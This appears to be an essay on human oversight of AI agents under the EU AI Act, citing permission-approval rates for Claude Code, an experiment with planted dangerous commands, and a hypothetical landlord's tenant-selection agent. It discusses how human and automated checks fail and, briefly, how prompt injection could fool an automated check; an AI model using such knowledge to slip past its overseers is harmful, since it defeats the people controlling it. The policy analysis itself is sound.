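This danger is real, but it should arise less often than it might seem. Someone who monitors an agent on a dashboard hasn't considered the applicant's file, so the decision about her is still solely automated. Sarra would let human involvement take a decision outside Article 22 only if that involvement is specific and traceable and determines the outcome. Regulators should adopt that test before 2027, because companies will be tempted to count dashboard monitoring as human involvement.

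### Do overseers catch mistakes?

The older evidence is discouraging. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that such policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate. The Polish job centres, where staff could override the software but rarely did, fit his account.

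Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so planting a bad one would be a better test of whether users check them than the approval rate is. The Dutch data protection authority suggested this test for reviewers in general.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, it replaced one ordinary request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

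The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A law that made people approve every step would therefore provide little oversight.

Anthropic published these results to defend a change to its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own files. But more motivated users would have to do several times better to close the gap. The company's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. People may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, which would explain some of the difference.

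People pay more attention when they are asked about something important. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections are presumably about taste or priorities rather than safety, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors. It does show that the same people who click through a hundred small requests will read a page describing what the agent is about to do. Oversight of agents would probably work better if people reviewed five such plans a day instead of five hundred small requests.

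### A landlord's agent

Suppose a company in Vienna uses an AI agent to let 600 flats. It receives 180 applications for one of them. The agent buys credit scores, ranks the applicants, invites ten to a viewing, answers their questions and signs a lease with one of them at eleven at night. A nurse with a steady income ranks 74th because her credit file contains someone else's debt.

The agent is probably high-risk. The European Commission's draft covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness for access to housing, and the Article 6(3) exemption doesn't apply because the agent profiles the applicants. If the company had bought a general-purpose agent whose developer had really excluded such uses, the company might have to meet the developer's duties. But Annex III doesn't list tenant selection itself. If the agent ignored creditworthiness and ranked people by their previous landlords'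 references, it could well fall outside the high-risk rules and still prevent the nurse from getting the flat.

The duties don't apply until December 2027, so this makes no practical difference before then. After that, the company needs a competent overseer. The cheapest arrangement is for a manager to approve each lease before the agent signs it. He reads the winner's file, finds a reliable tenant and approves. His decision about that tenant is sound, but he hasn't looked at the other 179 applicants. The decision about the nurse came earlier, when the agent left her off the list for viewings, much as software removes job applicants before a recruiter sees the shortlist.

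The applicant can still invoke Article 22. The company will say that it needed automation to enter into a contract, since reading 180 applications at ten minutes each takes 30 hours. She can answer that the agent could have rejected incomplete applications and passed a few dozen plausible ones to an employee. The company can't easily rely on her consent, because in a city with few flats she was hardly free to refuse. The landlord authorised the agent to act, but that permission binds only the landlord.

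If the company accepts that it owes her a review, an employee may find the incorrect debt on Monday and agree that she should have been near the top. But somebody else will have had a valid lease since the previous Thursday, so the employee can offer her at most first place in the queue for another flat.

A short pause would solve much of this. The agent could send the refusals with the main reason for each, then wait two days before signing. If the rent is €1,200 a month, the wait would cost the landlord about €80. The nurse could point out the mistake while the flat was still free, and an employee would have to read only the objections. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 clearly requires such a pause, though a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of proportionate oversight.

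### Four predictions

1. Companies will rarely cite consent or contracts to explain why nobody oversaw a high-risk agent, and most disputes will be about whether the agent was high-risk or the oversight real. This would be wrong if consent or a contract decided more than a quarter of the first 20 published rulings on Article 14.

2. Many developers will wrongly exempt agents that rank or score people. A regulator can test this by taking 50 agents from the EU database that their developers registered as exempt under Article 6(3) and examining what they do. If fewer than five turn out to be high-risk, the prediction fails. The test will miss developers who never register because they don't think that Annex III applies to them, so it is more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

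3. Overseers who approve an agent's actions one by one will miss most serious errors. Companies could refute this with planted errors in real work, if employees who handle at least 50 requests a day still caught more than half. This is the safest of the four predictions, although professionals who answer for the result should do better than Anthropic's testers.

4. No European authority will fine anyone before 2030 for failing to oversee an AI agent under the AI Act. A single such fine would refute it. The duties start in December 2027, and regulators have been slow with similar rules, as Uber's drivers found. But a dramatic accident could speed things up, and so could a regulator that wants to make its name, so this prediction is the least certain.

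### If the software checks better than people do

Anthropic's experiment supports the view that human oversight isn't worth saving. The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding a human to the software would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Even that small contribution may disappear as models improve, and a law that requires a human could then make agents slower without making anyone safer.

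For routine approvals, the objection is largely correct. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that an automated check is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but notes that it still fails in 11% of cases. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. An attacker who learns how to fool the automated check can use the same trick on every company that relies on it. Tired human reviewers also make many mistakes, but they don't all make the same one at the same time.

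The testers also saw only the text of a command, which software reads very well. Reviewers contribute most when they know something that the system doesn't. The landlord's employee could be no better than the agent at predicting unpaid rent and still catch its mistake if he had the nurse's letter saying that the debt isn't hers. A better model can't learn that from a wrong credit file, but it could and should ask the nurse before rejecting her.

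Some disputes are about whether a basis for a decision is acceptable, even if the predictions are accurate. An agent might predict perfectly which tenants will stay longest and therefore prefer people without children. Legislators and courts have to decide whether a landlord may choose tenants that way, and someone at the company has to answer for the choice. More accurate software doesn't remove either responsibility, though it may make the choice harder to notice.

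The case for human review depends on what the reviewer is asked to do. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. If reviewers with enough time and better information than the agent still did no better in a fair test, a company should let software make the routine checks and move its reviewers to complaints. It would then need to make sure people like the nurse could reach the reviewers before the agent signs the lease.
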